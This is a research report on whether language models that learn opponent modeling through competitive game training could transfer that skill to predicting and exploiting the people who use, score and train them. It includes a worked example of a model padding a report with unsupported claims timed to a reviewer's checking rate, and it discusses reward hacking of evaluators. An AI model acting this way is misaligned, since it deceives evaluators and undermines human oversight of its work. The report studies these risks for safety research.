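# Whether opponent modeling learned in competitive training transfers to modeling human overseers

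## The question and the five steps in the argument

Opponent modeling means estimating what another player believes, wants or will do, and using that estimate to choose one's own move. Poker players and negotiators do it. Some researchers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in games against other agents, where estimating the opponent well can help them do better. People may later use such a model, score its answers and decide how to train it further. The question is whether learning to predict and exploit opponents in the games also helps the model predict or exploit those people.

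### A bluffing game and a human reviewer

Kuhn Poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts in one chip and receives one card. A player may check or bet one more chip, and a player who faces a bet may call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had small language models play this game against themselves and adjusted the models after each batch of games to make winning play more likely.

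The opponent's strategy matters when a player holding the queen faces a bet. A player with the jack should always fold to a bet, since the jack cannot win, and a player with the king should always call. With the queen, folding costs one chip, while calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack a fraction $b$ of the time. A bet then comes from the jack with probability $b/(1+b)$, and calling returns $2(b-1)/(1+b)$ chips on average. That is better than losing one chip by folding exactly when $b$ is above one third. The right move therefore depends on the opponent's bluffing rate, which the player cannot see and must estimate. That estimate is a simple opponent model, and calling or folding according to it is a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected reward given a forecast of what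 the others will do.

Now suppose the same model writes a report, and a human reviewer scores it. She has twenty minutes and cannot check every claim. Say that a confident but unsupported claim raises the score by one point if she doesn't check it and lowers it by three if she does. Such claims raise the score on average as long as she checks fewer than one in four of them. The numbers are invented, but the decision has the same structure as the one with the queen facing a bet, because the better action depends on a habit of the other party that the model can't see.

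What, if anything, does the model carry over from the first setting to the second? It might carry over nothing, or only a general skill with expected values, which would help with the report but has no particular bearing on the reviewer. It might also carry over skill at predicting what the other party will do, or a tendency to treat the other party as someone to beat. Only these last two, which are distinct, should worry the reviewer.

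### How a model comes to play games and to please reviewers

A language model's developer first pretrains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next piece of text well. People wrote most of that text, and much of it shows people persuading, flattering and misleading one another. The model therefore has plenty of material for predicting human behavior before competitive training begins.

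Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces an output, a rule assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. In self-play, a model plays against current or earlier copies of itself. *SPIRAL* uses a single set of weights for both sides. The prompt identifies which side the model is playing, the model writes out its reasoning and a move, and the turn passes to the other side. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because one side can have a built-in advantage, Liu and colleagues subtract the running average reward for that side in that game and use the difference to update the weights. When the model improves on one side, the other side faces a stronger opponent, so the difficulty rises without anyone writing harder problems.

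The reward contains no term for understanding the opponent. A model gets its point for winning, however it won.

Games differ in how far the players' interests clash. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the interests partly overlap, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, distinguishes both from common-interest games, in which all players want the same outcome. A game's type depends on its scoring rule, not its theme. In *SPIRAL*, for example, Liu and colleagues score a negotiation game as zero-sum, although real bargains usually leave room for both sides to gain. In this report, "competitive training" means reinforcement learning in which one agent's reward falls when another's rises, wholly or in part. This covers zero-sum games and the contested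 part of mixed-motive ones.

Human-feedback training, often abbreviated RLHF, uses the same training method with a different source of reward. People rate or compare a model's answers. Because people are too slow to score millions of outputs, the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings and supply the reward. Here too, a model gains by producing what someone else will favor. But a rater does not lose a point each time the model gains one, and this report later discusses whether the arrangement should be called a game at all.

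### Users, evaluators and trainers

An overseer is any person who uses, evaluates or trains a model. A user sees one conversation and acts on the answers. An evaluator scores outputs, often against written criteria, and may see hundreds of them from the same model. A trainer chooses the data and the rewards and can change the weights. A model exploits a user if it wins trust or compliance that its answer does not merit, and an evaluator if it wins a score that its work does not merit. Exploiting a trainer is less direct, since the model would have to anticipate how its present behavior affects its later training. One person can have more than one role, as the reviewer with twenty minutes does if her scores are used to train a reward model.

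Evaluators matter most for safety, because other people rely on their verdicts. Kumar and Garrabrant explain why in *Thoughts on Human Models*, using the example of an advanced system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its builders run it on invented city data, review the plans and find them sensible. If the system has a lot of information about transit and little about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system designed it to win their approval. In that case, the builders' review is no longer an independent check on the plan's quality.

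Kumar and Garrabrant go further and place human modeling "very close to human manipulation in design space". Their claim covers models of people from any source. This report examines the narrower argument that competition against other agents is one such source.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument for transfer runs as follows.

1. Competitive training teaches models to model their opponents.
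2. The skill reaches beyond the game in which the model learned it.
3. The skill fits people, and not only copies of the model.
4. The model applies the skill to overseers, whom nobody presents to it as opponents.
5. The skill adds something to what pretraining and human-feedback training already supply.

The case for the opening premise is the queen's dilemma. When the best move depends on what the other player does, reward should favor whatever computation forecasts the other player. The trouble is that a player can win without one. In a two-player zero-sum game there is always an equilibrium policy, a way of playing from which no player gains by deviating alone. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, such a policy guarantees a certain payoff even if the other player departs from equilibrium. Training might push a model toward that, or merely toward knowing the rules better than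 it did. (The next section takes up what counts as an opponent model, and how one would recognize it.)

If the model does learn to forecast its opponents, it may have learned rules specific to poker, such as "a second bet in a row is usually a bluff", or something closer to theory of mind, which Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, define as the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The poker rule is no use in a report review, but a habit of asking what the other party knows, and what they will do about it, is useful in nearly any setting. Either would win at Kuhn Poker, so we can't tell from the model's wins which one it has learned.

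Another objection is that in self-play the opponent has the same weights as the model, so the model can predict the opponent's moves by working out what it would do in the same position. This may work very well against a copy but poorly against a human reviewer who gets tired, has criteria set by her employer and dislikes certain punctuation. To predict her, the model needs to know how people differ from it, and self-play alone provides no examples of this.

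The premise about overseers concerns what the model does. Game prompts make clear who the opponent is. The Kuhn Poker prompt in *EpiAgent* (2026), a more recent self-play project, includes an instruction to win and lists analyzing opponent behavior among the model's capabilities. The prompt in *MAGE* (2026) identifies the opponent by number. A request for a report includes nothing like this and may not even mention the reviewer. To use the game skill, the model would have to infer unprompted that someone will score the work and that predicting her response would raise the score, and then act on that prediction.

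The last step is to show that competitive training caused the model to model its overseers. This is difficult because pretraining already exposes a language model to a great deal of text about what impresses people, and human-feedback training then rewards it directly for impressing them. A few hundred further rounds of three-card poker may have no measurable effect. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world was much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. A language model that learns poker through self-play has already been trained on human text.

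### How the argument can break

Some of these premises can be true while others are false. Simulated robots illustrate this, though they are very different from language models. In OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, humanoid figures learned sumo wrestling by trying to push each other out of a ring. The researchers then exposed a trained wrestler to simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and it stayed on its feet, while figures trained only to walk fell over immediately. Yet OpenAI also found that some policies fit particular opponents so closely that they failed against new ones, until the researchers varied the opponents in training. Transferring to a new task is therefore different from coping with a new opponent. The wrestler also stayed upright through balance rather than opponent modeling, so even when a skill learned in competition does transfer, it may not be opponent modeling.

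The premises also do not form a strict chain in which each presupposes the one before. A model could treat its reviewer as an opponent but predict her badly because it expects her to reason as it does. It would then be trying to exploit her without the skill to do so, and the attempt might be easy to catch. Another model could predict her very well and use its predictions only to answer the question she meant to ask.

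The full conclusion needs all five premises, and arguments of this form tend to seem stronger than they are. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give all five together about 33%. If some premises fail, however, weaker conclusions still hold, and they call for different responses. If only the claim that competition adds something is false, overseers still face a model that can predict and exploit them, but removing poker from training will not help. If only the claim that the model turns its skill on overseers is false, the model still has the skill, and a later prompt or round of training could bring it out.

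### Having the skill, using it, and owing it to the games

Much confusion on this subject comes from failing to separate whether a model has a skill, whether it uses the skill on overseers, and where the skill came from. Even within a game, a model can have a skill without using it well. *EpiAgent* lists inferring the opponent's type, predicting the next move and planning an action as separate abilities, and a player can be good at one and bad at another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the model holds a jack, judges from earlier rounds that its opponent has strong cards or bluffs consistently, and concludes that a bet might exploit the opponent's "aggressive calling pattern". This reasoning contains an opponent model of sorts, but the bet is a terrible idea, because a bet with the jack wins only if the opponent folds, and a player who calls aggressively is unlikely to fold.

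A model that uses its forecast of a person may still not use it against them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes greater theory of mind as "dual-use", because manipulation and deception require it, and so does much ordinary helpfulness. A tutor who foresees where a student will go wrong, for example, is modeling the student. A model exploits a person when it uses its forecast to get a score or a decision that the person would withhold if she saw how the model got it. When that person is an evaluator, this is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

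Competitive training might also change a model's dispositions without changing its abilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes the capabilities that competitive settings select for from dispositions such as aggression or dishonesty, though it notes that the two may not be fully independent. A model could finish game training no better at modeling people but somewhat more inclined to treat them as rivals. That would matter to overseers, but no skill would have transferred. In early 2025, the survey listed whether the effects of such training persist after fine-tuning, or on tasks outside the original training distribution, among the questions that "remain largely unanswered".

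Each question needs its own test. One can test whether a model has the skill by asking it to predict a reviewer's scores and comparing its predictions with the scores she gives. One can test whether it uses the skill by keeping the task fixed, changing what the model knows about the reviewer, and checking whether the report changes in ways that suit her weaknesses rather than her needs. Testing whether the skill came from competitive training requires two copies of the same model, with the same pretraining and human-feedback training, only one of which has played the games. The other should get an equal amount of reinforcement learning on something without an opponent, such as arithmetic problems, because more training of any kind might make a model better at guessing what a reviewer wants.

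## What it takes to model an opponent

A model that keeps winning a game may be doing one of several things. It may follow a fixed policy, playing the same way against every opponent. It may predict the opponent's next action from how often the opponent has taken each action before. It may track what the opponent believes, including what the opponent expects it to do. Or it may act to change those beliefs or what the opponent learns. Win rates don't distinguish between these possibilities, and discussions of opponent modeling often conflate them. The distinction matters for overseers because a fixed policy for poker contains no information about other agents that could transfer to modeling a reviewer.

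### Matching pennies

Two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, the matcher's average payoff per round is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. A matcher who always shows heads wins seven rounds in ten and earns +0.4 a round on average. A matcher who copies the opponent's proportions, showing heads 70% of the time, earns only +0.16. Flipping a fair coin is the equilibrium policy here, and it earns an average of 0 against any opponent.

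Suppose the matcher keeps showing heads against a new person who shows heads only 30% of the time. The matcher now loses an average of 0.4 a round, while the coin flipper still averages 0. A wrong opponent model can therefore be worse than none. If the new person's bias is as strong as the old one's, and $w$ is the probability that it is in the same direction, using the old forecast earns an average of $0.4(2w-1)$ a round, which is positive only when $w$ is above one half.

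The matcher's habit of counting moves is still useful against a new person, but carrying over her old count prolongs the damage. Suppose she tallied 70 heads and 30 tails over 100 rounds with the first opponent, then adds the second opponent's moves to the same tally. Heads will stay in the lead for about another 100 rounds, and she will lose about 40 points. If she starts a new tally instead, she will usually notice the change within a handful of rounds.

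A player who wins by always showing heads may be following a fixed policy that happens to suit the opponent, or may be forecasting the opponent's moves and choosing heads each time. Against an opponent who never changes, both lead to the same play, so it is hard to tell from a winning record which the player is doing. To find out, one has to change the opponent and see whether the player's choices change too.

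### From history to payoff

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, break the path from experience to reward into steps, using a two-action game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker has the matcher's role:

$$h_t \rightarrow \hat{q}_t \rightarrow \mathrm{BR}(\hat{q}_t) \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow r_t$$

The history $h_t$ contains both players' past actions and the player's own payoffs. The player uses it to form a forecast $\hat{q}_t$, the probability that the opponent will take a given action in round $t$. The best response, BR, is for a seeker to match the opponent's more likely move and for a hider to avoid it. The player then takes an action $a_t$, the opponent's actual move determines the payoff $r_t$, and the round is added to the history. A player with a fixed policy acts without forming a forecast.

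A player can fail at one step while doing well at another. The poker model had a usable forecast when it described its opponent as an eager caller, but it responded badly by betting a jack into that opponent. A poor forecast can also lead to a good move. Xie and colleagues point out that in a game with two actions, every forecast on the same side of one half leads to the same move. Against the opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, a matcher who puts the chance of heads at 51% and one who puts it at 99% both show heads and earn +0.4. A matcher who puts it at exactly 50% has a smaller squared error than the one at 99% (0.04 against about 0.08), but has no reason to prefer heads and may earn nothing. So payoffs can rise while forecasts stay poor, and a better forecast doesn't guarantee a better payoff.

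This is not reassuring about the reviewer who has twenty minutes, because a model would only need to know whether she checks fewer than one claim in four to exploit her, not her exact checking rate.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A tally of an opponent's past moves is enough to predict them if their habits don't respond to the other player. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, argue that deeper modeling becomes necessary when the players' actions affect each other. Each then has a reason to predict the other's predictions, and in principle this regress has no end. If the other player's actions cannot affect you, what they expect of you makes no difference to you.

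Researchers limit how many levels deep a player reasons about its opponent's reasoning, and write this depth as $k$. *Reading wild minds* used artificial players of this kind to hide fruit in one of two hands, while primates of seven species tried to find it. The 0-ToM (theory of mind) hider tracks how often the primate picks each hand, assumes that these habits change slowly, and puts the fruit where it predicts the primate won't look. This extends fictitious play, an older method that responds to the frequencies of the other player's past moves. The 1-ToM hider assumes that the primate is a 0-ToM player trying to predict the hider. A 2-ToM player allows for opponents who reason like a 1-ToM player, and each higher level adds another step.

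Matching pennies shows how much a player can gain from the extra level of modeling. Suppose the opponent, who wants to mismatch, tallies the matcher's moves and has counted six heads and four tails. He expects heads, so he shows tails. A matcher who works out what he expects also shows tails, and wins. The tally is now six to five, and the same thing happens again. At six all he has no expectation and the round is a toss-up, but her move tips the tally, so she can predict his next move. From then on she wins about every other round and breaks even on the rest, for an average of half a point per round. If she picks at random whenever the tally is level, his moves split roughly evenly between heads and tails, so she would have found nothing to exploit by only counting them.

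Deeper models require tracking more information, though. In the simulator that Xie and colleagues used, 2 numbers describe the state of a ToM0 player, 13 that of a ToM1 player and 37 that of a ToM2 player. They also constructed pairs of states that give the same probability now but change differently after the next move, so predicting one round correctly may not be enough to predict the next. A deeper model can also do worse than a simple one. If the opponent simply likes heads and keeps no tally, a matcher who assumes there is a tally shows heads about half the time and misses the +0.4 that plain counting would have earned.

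Frequencies often predict an opponent's behavior well, but Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind should explain why others act as they do, and that this could help in rare situations. That seems right for reviewers. If a reviewer checks the same share of claims whatever she reads, a count of her past checks is enough to predict her behavior. But if two bad reports would make her suspicious, that count will mislead just when her behavior changes, and a model would need some estimate of what she has come to expect.

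The next step is influencing the opponent. A pool hustler loses a few low-stakes games so that his opponent will agree to a high-stakes one. He has to predict what the opponent will do, estimate what the opponent believes, and judge how his own play will change that belief. He also needs a later game with higher stakes. Against the tally keeper above, each round the matcher loses on purpose produces only one extra win, so at constant stakes the matcher gains nothing overall.

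### Why self-play can do without a model

In a two-player zero-sum game, training against a copy of itself may leave a model with no reason to predict any opponent. In matching pennies, a matcher who shows heads with probability $p$ can lose up to $|2p-1|$ per round on average to an opponent who notices the bias. Only $p=\tfrac{1}{2}$ reduces this worst-case loss to zero. In self-play the opponent keeps learning, so it can find and exploit any bias. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time, where neither can gain by changing strategy.

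Once both sides play their equilibrium strategies, opponent modeling gives no advantage. When $q=\tfrac{1}{2}$, the payoff is 0 for every $p$, so even the best forecaster does no better than chance. Similarly, in Kuhn Poker, calling and folding with the queen have the same expected payoff against an opponent who bluffs with exactly one jack in three, so knowing the bluffing rate no longer helps. The reward for a good forecast shrinks as the opponent approaches equilibrium.

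Not every learning method reaches the equilibrium where self-play can settle. In matching pennies, when the opponent leans toward heads, a matcher who adjusts toward higher payoff shows more heads. The opponent then shifts to tails, the matcher follows, and the two can circle indefinitely around the equilibrium, in which each shows heads half the time. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of learners on a repeated version of the game, in 50 runs. At the end of training, the probability of equilibrium play was 0% for ordinary learners with exact gradients and 98.8% for learners that anticipated each other's next update. The researchers suggest that these learners take into account that exploiting a lean now exposes them to exploitation after the opponent's next update. Modeling the opponent during training thus produced a policy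 that ignores the opponent's behavior.

The chase doesn't necessarily teach opponent modeling either. The training algorithm updates the weights between batches of games, shifting the policy from playing mostly heads to mostly tails and back. These updates adapt the policy to the opponent slowly, and the policy need not use any information about the opponent during a game.

The argument is much weaker outside two-player zero-sum games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, some cooperative and some not. A player who has learned one equilibrium has no guarantee against a partner who has learned another, so it helps to know what kind of partner one is playing.

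### Conditions that reward a model

The simplest condition for opponent modeling is that opponents vary. Suppose that in matching pennies, half of all opponents show heads 70% of the time and half show it 30% of the time. A matcher who plays any fixed mix of heads and tails averages zero across them, so any gain comes from telling the two kinds apart. Watching one move and betting on a repeat averages +0.16 on the next round. Choosing the side shown most often in three observed moves averages about +0.23, and the average approaches +0.4 as the number of observed moves grows.

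That calculation also requires repeated play. In a single round with a stranger, the matcher has no history to draw on, only her expectations about people in general. A language model scored on many reports by the same reviewer could learn about that reviewer in particular if it can see her earlier scores, or if training on them has already shaped its weights. Otherwise it too has only its expectations about people in general.

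Training against varied opponents rewards an agent for identifying them when the right move against one is the wrong move against another. Variety does not always produce an opponent model, since a sumo wrestler with good balance can cope with many opponents without identifying any of them. An agent can predict opponents with fixed habits by counting how often they make each move, so it has a reason to track beliefs only when opponents adapt.

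When a game has hidden information, an opponent's actions are evidence about it, as a bet is in Kuhn Poker. Communication also lets a player change what the opponent thinks. *BEDA* (Li, Li et al., 2025) studies a game with both, in which a keeper tries to talk a burglar into opening the wrong container. A small trained classifier estimates which facts about the scene the burglar knows. A language model with frozen weights then writes the keeper's next line around a fact the burglar probably doesn't know. With GPT-4.1-nano as the keeper, this raised the success rate from 52.7% to 73.3%. Random guesses about the burglar's knowledge gave 59.3%, so about a third of the gain came from the procedure and the rest from estimating that knowledge accurately. The burglar was also a language model, and the classifier learned from dialogues labeled with what each party knew, information that a win or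 a loss doesn't provide.

### Building the model in

Some researchers build an opponent model directly instead of relying on reward to produce one. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network, ToMnet, solely to predict the behavior of simulated agents that moved around a small grid collecting colored objects. ToMnet compressed a few past episodes of one agent into a summary, then used the summary and the current episode to predict what the agent would do next. It thus combines a general expectation about all the agents it trained on, stored in its weights, with a specific estimate for the current agent. The general expectation fits the training population. In a test with agents that moved at random according to fixed tendencies, a network trained on one "species" predicted new members of that species better than members of another, while a network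 trained on both species handled both.

ToMnet also passed a version of a classic false-belief test. In the test, an agent sees its favorite object, then walks away to reach a required goal, and the object sometimes moves while the agent is too far away to notice. Although ToMnet's input included the whole grid, it predicted that the agent would head back to the old location. It made this kind of prediction even when no objects had moved during its training. However, it still predicted that distant changes would have some effect on the agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train on belief reports from the agents themselves to get explicit statements of what an agent believed, and they say that real settings rarely offer such access.

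The network learned to predict how agents act on false beliefs just by watching them, without ever competing against anyone. This part of theory of mind can therefore be learned without competition, at least on a small grid.

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues use a language model to forecast another agent's behavior in words during play. The model proposes guesses about the agent's strategy, such as "it may be countering my last move", and predicts the agent's next behavior from each guess. A correct prediction moves the guess's value 30% of the way toward 1, and a wrong one moves it 30% of the way toward −1. The system uses a guess for planning once its value reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to reach that threshold, and a single miss then lowers its value to about 0.23. Cross and colleagues tested the system against many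 fixed and adaptive agents, a setting where quickly discarding an outdated forecast should help.

Foerster and colleagues put the model into the learning rule instead. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable settings of two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner moves $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1$ and treats the other agent as part of the scenery. Their method, known as LOLA, adds a term:

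$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

Here $\delta$ is agent 1's step size and $\eta$ is the assumed step size of agent 2. In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how agent 1's return changes as agent 2's settings change. The double derivative measures how agent 1's settings alter the direction in which agent 2 will learn. Together they push agent 1 toward policies that lead agent 2 to learn behavior that increases agent 1's return.

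In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner faced an ordinary one, it did better than its opponent, averaging −1.28 against −1.54. Each finished policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The policy responds to the opponent's moves without predicting them, because only the training procedure used an opponent model.

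LOLA also does worse when its model of the opponent is wrong. In its basic form, it reads the opponent's settings directly. In a coin-collecting game where taking a coin of the other agent's color hurts that agent, LOLA agents took their own color about 80% of the time with this access, and about 60% when they had to infer the settings from behavior. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) notes that this is false when two LOLA agents play each other, and that each then behaves "arrogantly", as if it could shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to a similar problem, which is that the agents act on the assumption that the opponent will respond.

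Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The full second-order calculation requires too much computation for large networks, so their method, Foresight Policy Optimization, approximates it. The method adds a term to a standard reinforcement-learning update to account for how the model's own change would affect its counterpart's learning, and how that would in turn affect the model. They trained by self-play, with one set of weights in both roles, so the counterpart whose learning the method anticipates is the model itself under a different prompt.

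Wang and colleagues trained models on either a competitive or a cooperative game. In Taboo, the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word before saying it by accident. In the cooperative game, a speaker reveals features of an object one at a time, and a listener tries to identify it in as few turns as possible. They then scored the models on seven other multi-agent games. Compared with the standard algorithm, training with the foresight term raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 56.67 to 59.13 after Taboo and from 56.16 to 59.29 after the cooperative game. Qwen3-14B gained less in both cases, and its final score was again slightly higher after the cooperative game. If the method does improve opponent modeling, the improvement doesn't appear to depend on competition. But their main results are rewards, win rates and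 benchmark scores, and as in matching pennies, all of these can improve without the model getting any better at predicting its counterpart.

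## Whether language models trained on games learn to model opponents

Most studies that train language models on games report how often the models win. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-7B, a small open model, play six games against itself, including Kuhn Poker. It then won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4, counting ties as half. Their method scores each move by the share of games containing it that the player went on to win, and trains the model toward moves that score above one half. A move's score therefore depends on how the opponent played. If the opponent bluffs often in Kuhn Poker, calling with the queen scores well, and the model can learn to call without learning that its opponent bluffs often. Zhang and colleagues measured win rates but did not test what the model expected its opponent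 to do.

Checking whether a language model has learned to model its opponent requires knowing the truth about that opponent, and nobody knows it when the opponent is a person or another language model. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using small programs as opponents in their hide-and-seek game. The simulator records the exact probability of the program's next move and, for programs that reason about the other player, the exact probability they assign to that player's next move.

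### Better play against a known opponent

Each test consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds. The seeker has the same role as the matcher in matching pennies, so scores range from −50 to +50 per match, and a player who chooses by coin flip averages 0. The language model's input included its role, the payoffs and the completed rounds, but not the kind of program it was facing.

Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged −13.5 as seeker and −14.4 as hider against ToM2, the most sophisticated of the training opponents, which made it easier to exploit than a player choosing at random. A version about ten times larger did no better, averaging −13.0 and −16.1.

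Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model on 9,600 decisions from its own earlier matches against six programs. For each decision, they gave it the move that would have won the round, but no information about what the opponent believed or how likely it was to make each move. Afterwards the model averaged +2.3 as seeker and −1.2 as hider against ToM2. This was supervised rather than competitive training, because the model received no reward for beating an opponent.

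The model gained almost 16 points, but it may not have learned to read its opponent. A coin flipper scores 0, so the model could have made nearly all of that gain just by becoming harder to predict. Its score of +2.3 means winning 523 rounds out of 1,000, and a fair coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. So the fine-tuned seeker may have been exploiting ToM2 slightly, or not at all. It also hadn't learned to be unpredictable to every opponent. Against GPT-5.4, a far more capable OpenAI model that it had not met in training, it averaged +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

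### What the trained model expected

Xie and colleagues tested beliefs in a related model, which was trained on the same kind of histories but with labels that also included the opponent's type and next move. Its play against ToM2 improved in both roles too. On six histories of ten rounds each, the researchers asked it how likely the opponent thought each of the model's own next moves was. Its average squared error was 0.0161, worse than the 0.0105 it would have got by always answering "one half".

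Its forecasts of the opponent's next move were also poor. Training reduced their error from 0.168 to 0.131, still much worse than the constant guess's 0.052. Six histories is a small sample, and Xie and colleagues could not fully verify that the weights they tested were the ones that had played the matches. Still, nothing in these results suggests that better beliefs led to the better play.

The model could learn to forecast opponents' actions when trained directly to do so. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the opponents' action probabilities and gave it each opponent's type and settings. Its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant guess's 0.059. But when they withheld the type and settings on a new set of matches, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training in which half the examples omitted those details, the error without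 them fell to 0.034, about a third lower than after the same amount of training with the details always included. Even then, forecasts of the simplest recursive opponent got worse, and forecasts of ToM2 were not clearly better than the constant guess.

Much of what the model had learned, then, was how a known type of opponent behaves, and it still had difficulty working out which type it was facing. This matters for transfer because a model would not be told a human reviewer's type and settings.

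### Reinforcement learning and a rule that is easy to beat

Xie and colleagues also ran several reinforcement-learning experiments, starting from the sibling model. The longest used 600 updates on a fixed set of recorded rounds. About half of the available reward was for correctly predicting the opponent's next move, and most of the rest was for choosing and playing the right reply to it. None was for the match score. This rewards opponent modeling more directly than rewarding wins does, so one might expect better forecasting than from ordinary self-play.

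In another run, the training rounds came from matches between the model and a frozen copy of itself, with the same reward and 300 updates. The average scores per match afterwards, as seeker and as hider, were:

| Training | Win-stay/lose-shift | ToM2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounds, 600 updates | +38.3 / +33.4 | +1.0 / +0.5 | −8.6 / −17.5 |
| Matches against a frozen copy, 300 updates | +26.9 / +27.2 | −1.5 / −0.3 | −11.9 / −10.4 |

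The high scores are against a program that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. Anyone who knows the last round can predict its next move perfectly without reasoning about beliefs. A seeker wins by choosing the side the program just showed if the program won, and the other side if it lost. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers had not trained on games, scored exactly 48 in all 20 matches against this program, losing one round and winning the other 49 in each.

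Against opponents that reason about the other player, the model trained for 600 updates did about as well as it would have by flipping a coin. Its average scores against six of these opponents, including three more sophisticated than any it had trained against, ranged from −2.2 to +1.0. It lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles, and more training did not consistently help. Between 100 and 600 updates, its seeker score improved from −14.1 to −8.6, while its hider score fell from −7.3 to −17.5.

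The 600-update run has no matched test of the model from before reinforcement learning, so even the +38.3 may not result from that training. The table does show that a model rewarded in training for predicting opponents can be very good at beating one opponent and bad at beating another.

Two smaller experiments distinguish more directly between earning a higher payoff and predicting the opponent. After 120 updates with a reward for accurate probabilities, a model's stated forecast, best reply and final move agreed more than 99% of the time. Yet its forecasts were less accurate than the constant guess, with an error of 0.117 against 0.078, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match. In the other experiment, a different model's average score as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3, even as its accuracy at naming the opponent's next move fell from 70% to 60%. That test had only six matches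 per role, too few to establish a general pattern.

### Giving GPT-5.4 the right belief

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, without training it on the game, to find out which part of opponent modeling is difficult for a stronger model. When they gave it the opponent's exact update rules and let it carry its own calculations forward, it computed the opponent's action probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027 over 24 matches, about twice that of the constant guess.

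They then tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches, giving it either its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief or the true value from the simulator. It chose the best move 36 times with its own estimate and 52 times with the true value, and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. It also chose better with true beliefs than with beliefs taken from other matches, so the improvement depended on the belief being correct, not just on being given a number.

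Using an opponent's belief takes much less work than inferring it. If GPT-5.4, as seeker, is told that the opponent expects it to choose heads with 70% probability, it should choose tails, as the matcher did against the tally keeper. It doesn't need to look at the history. To infer the 70% itself, it would have to work out how heavily the opponent weighs recent moves, whether the opponent is counting moves or imagining a player who counts them, and what the opponent has concluded from every round so far. Several answers may fit the same ten rounds.

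The histories did contain useful information. A predictor that Xie and colleagues trained on other matches with the same kinds of opponents had a forecast error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, although the predictor had already learned what kinds of opponents to expect.

This difference matters for overseers because they often state their beliefs outright. A reviewer who writes "I don't trust the cost figures, but the rest looks fine" has told the model what she will check. A model that is poor at inferring her beliefs from her past scores could still use that comment well.

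A smaller model made little use of correct beliefs, though. Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on a 7B model after 25 reinforcement learning updates. Replacing true beliefs with beliefs from other matches changed only 62 of its 600 moves, and its forecasts were not clearly better with the true beliefs. Because this test used a different format from the GPT-5.4 test and the models differ greatly in ability, the comparison doesn't show that game training made the smaller model worse at using beliefs.

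### Winning games of talk and hidden roles

Opponent modeling might matter more in games where players can talk, form alliances and lie than in hide-and-seek, which is a very narrow game. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. Some teams trained their models on games, while others relied on prompts and supporting software. The four games included Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, and Secret Mafia, in which two of six players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to vote them out.

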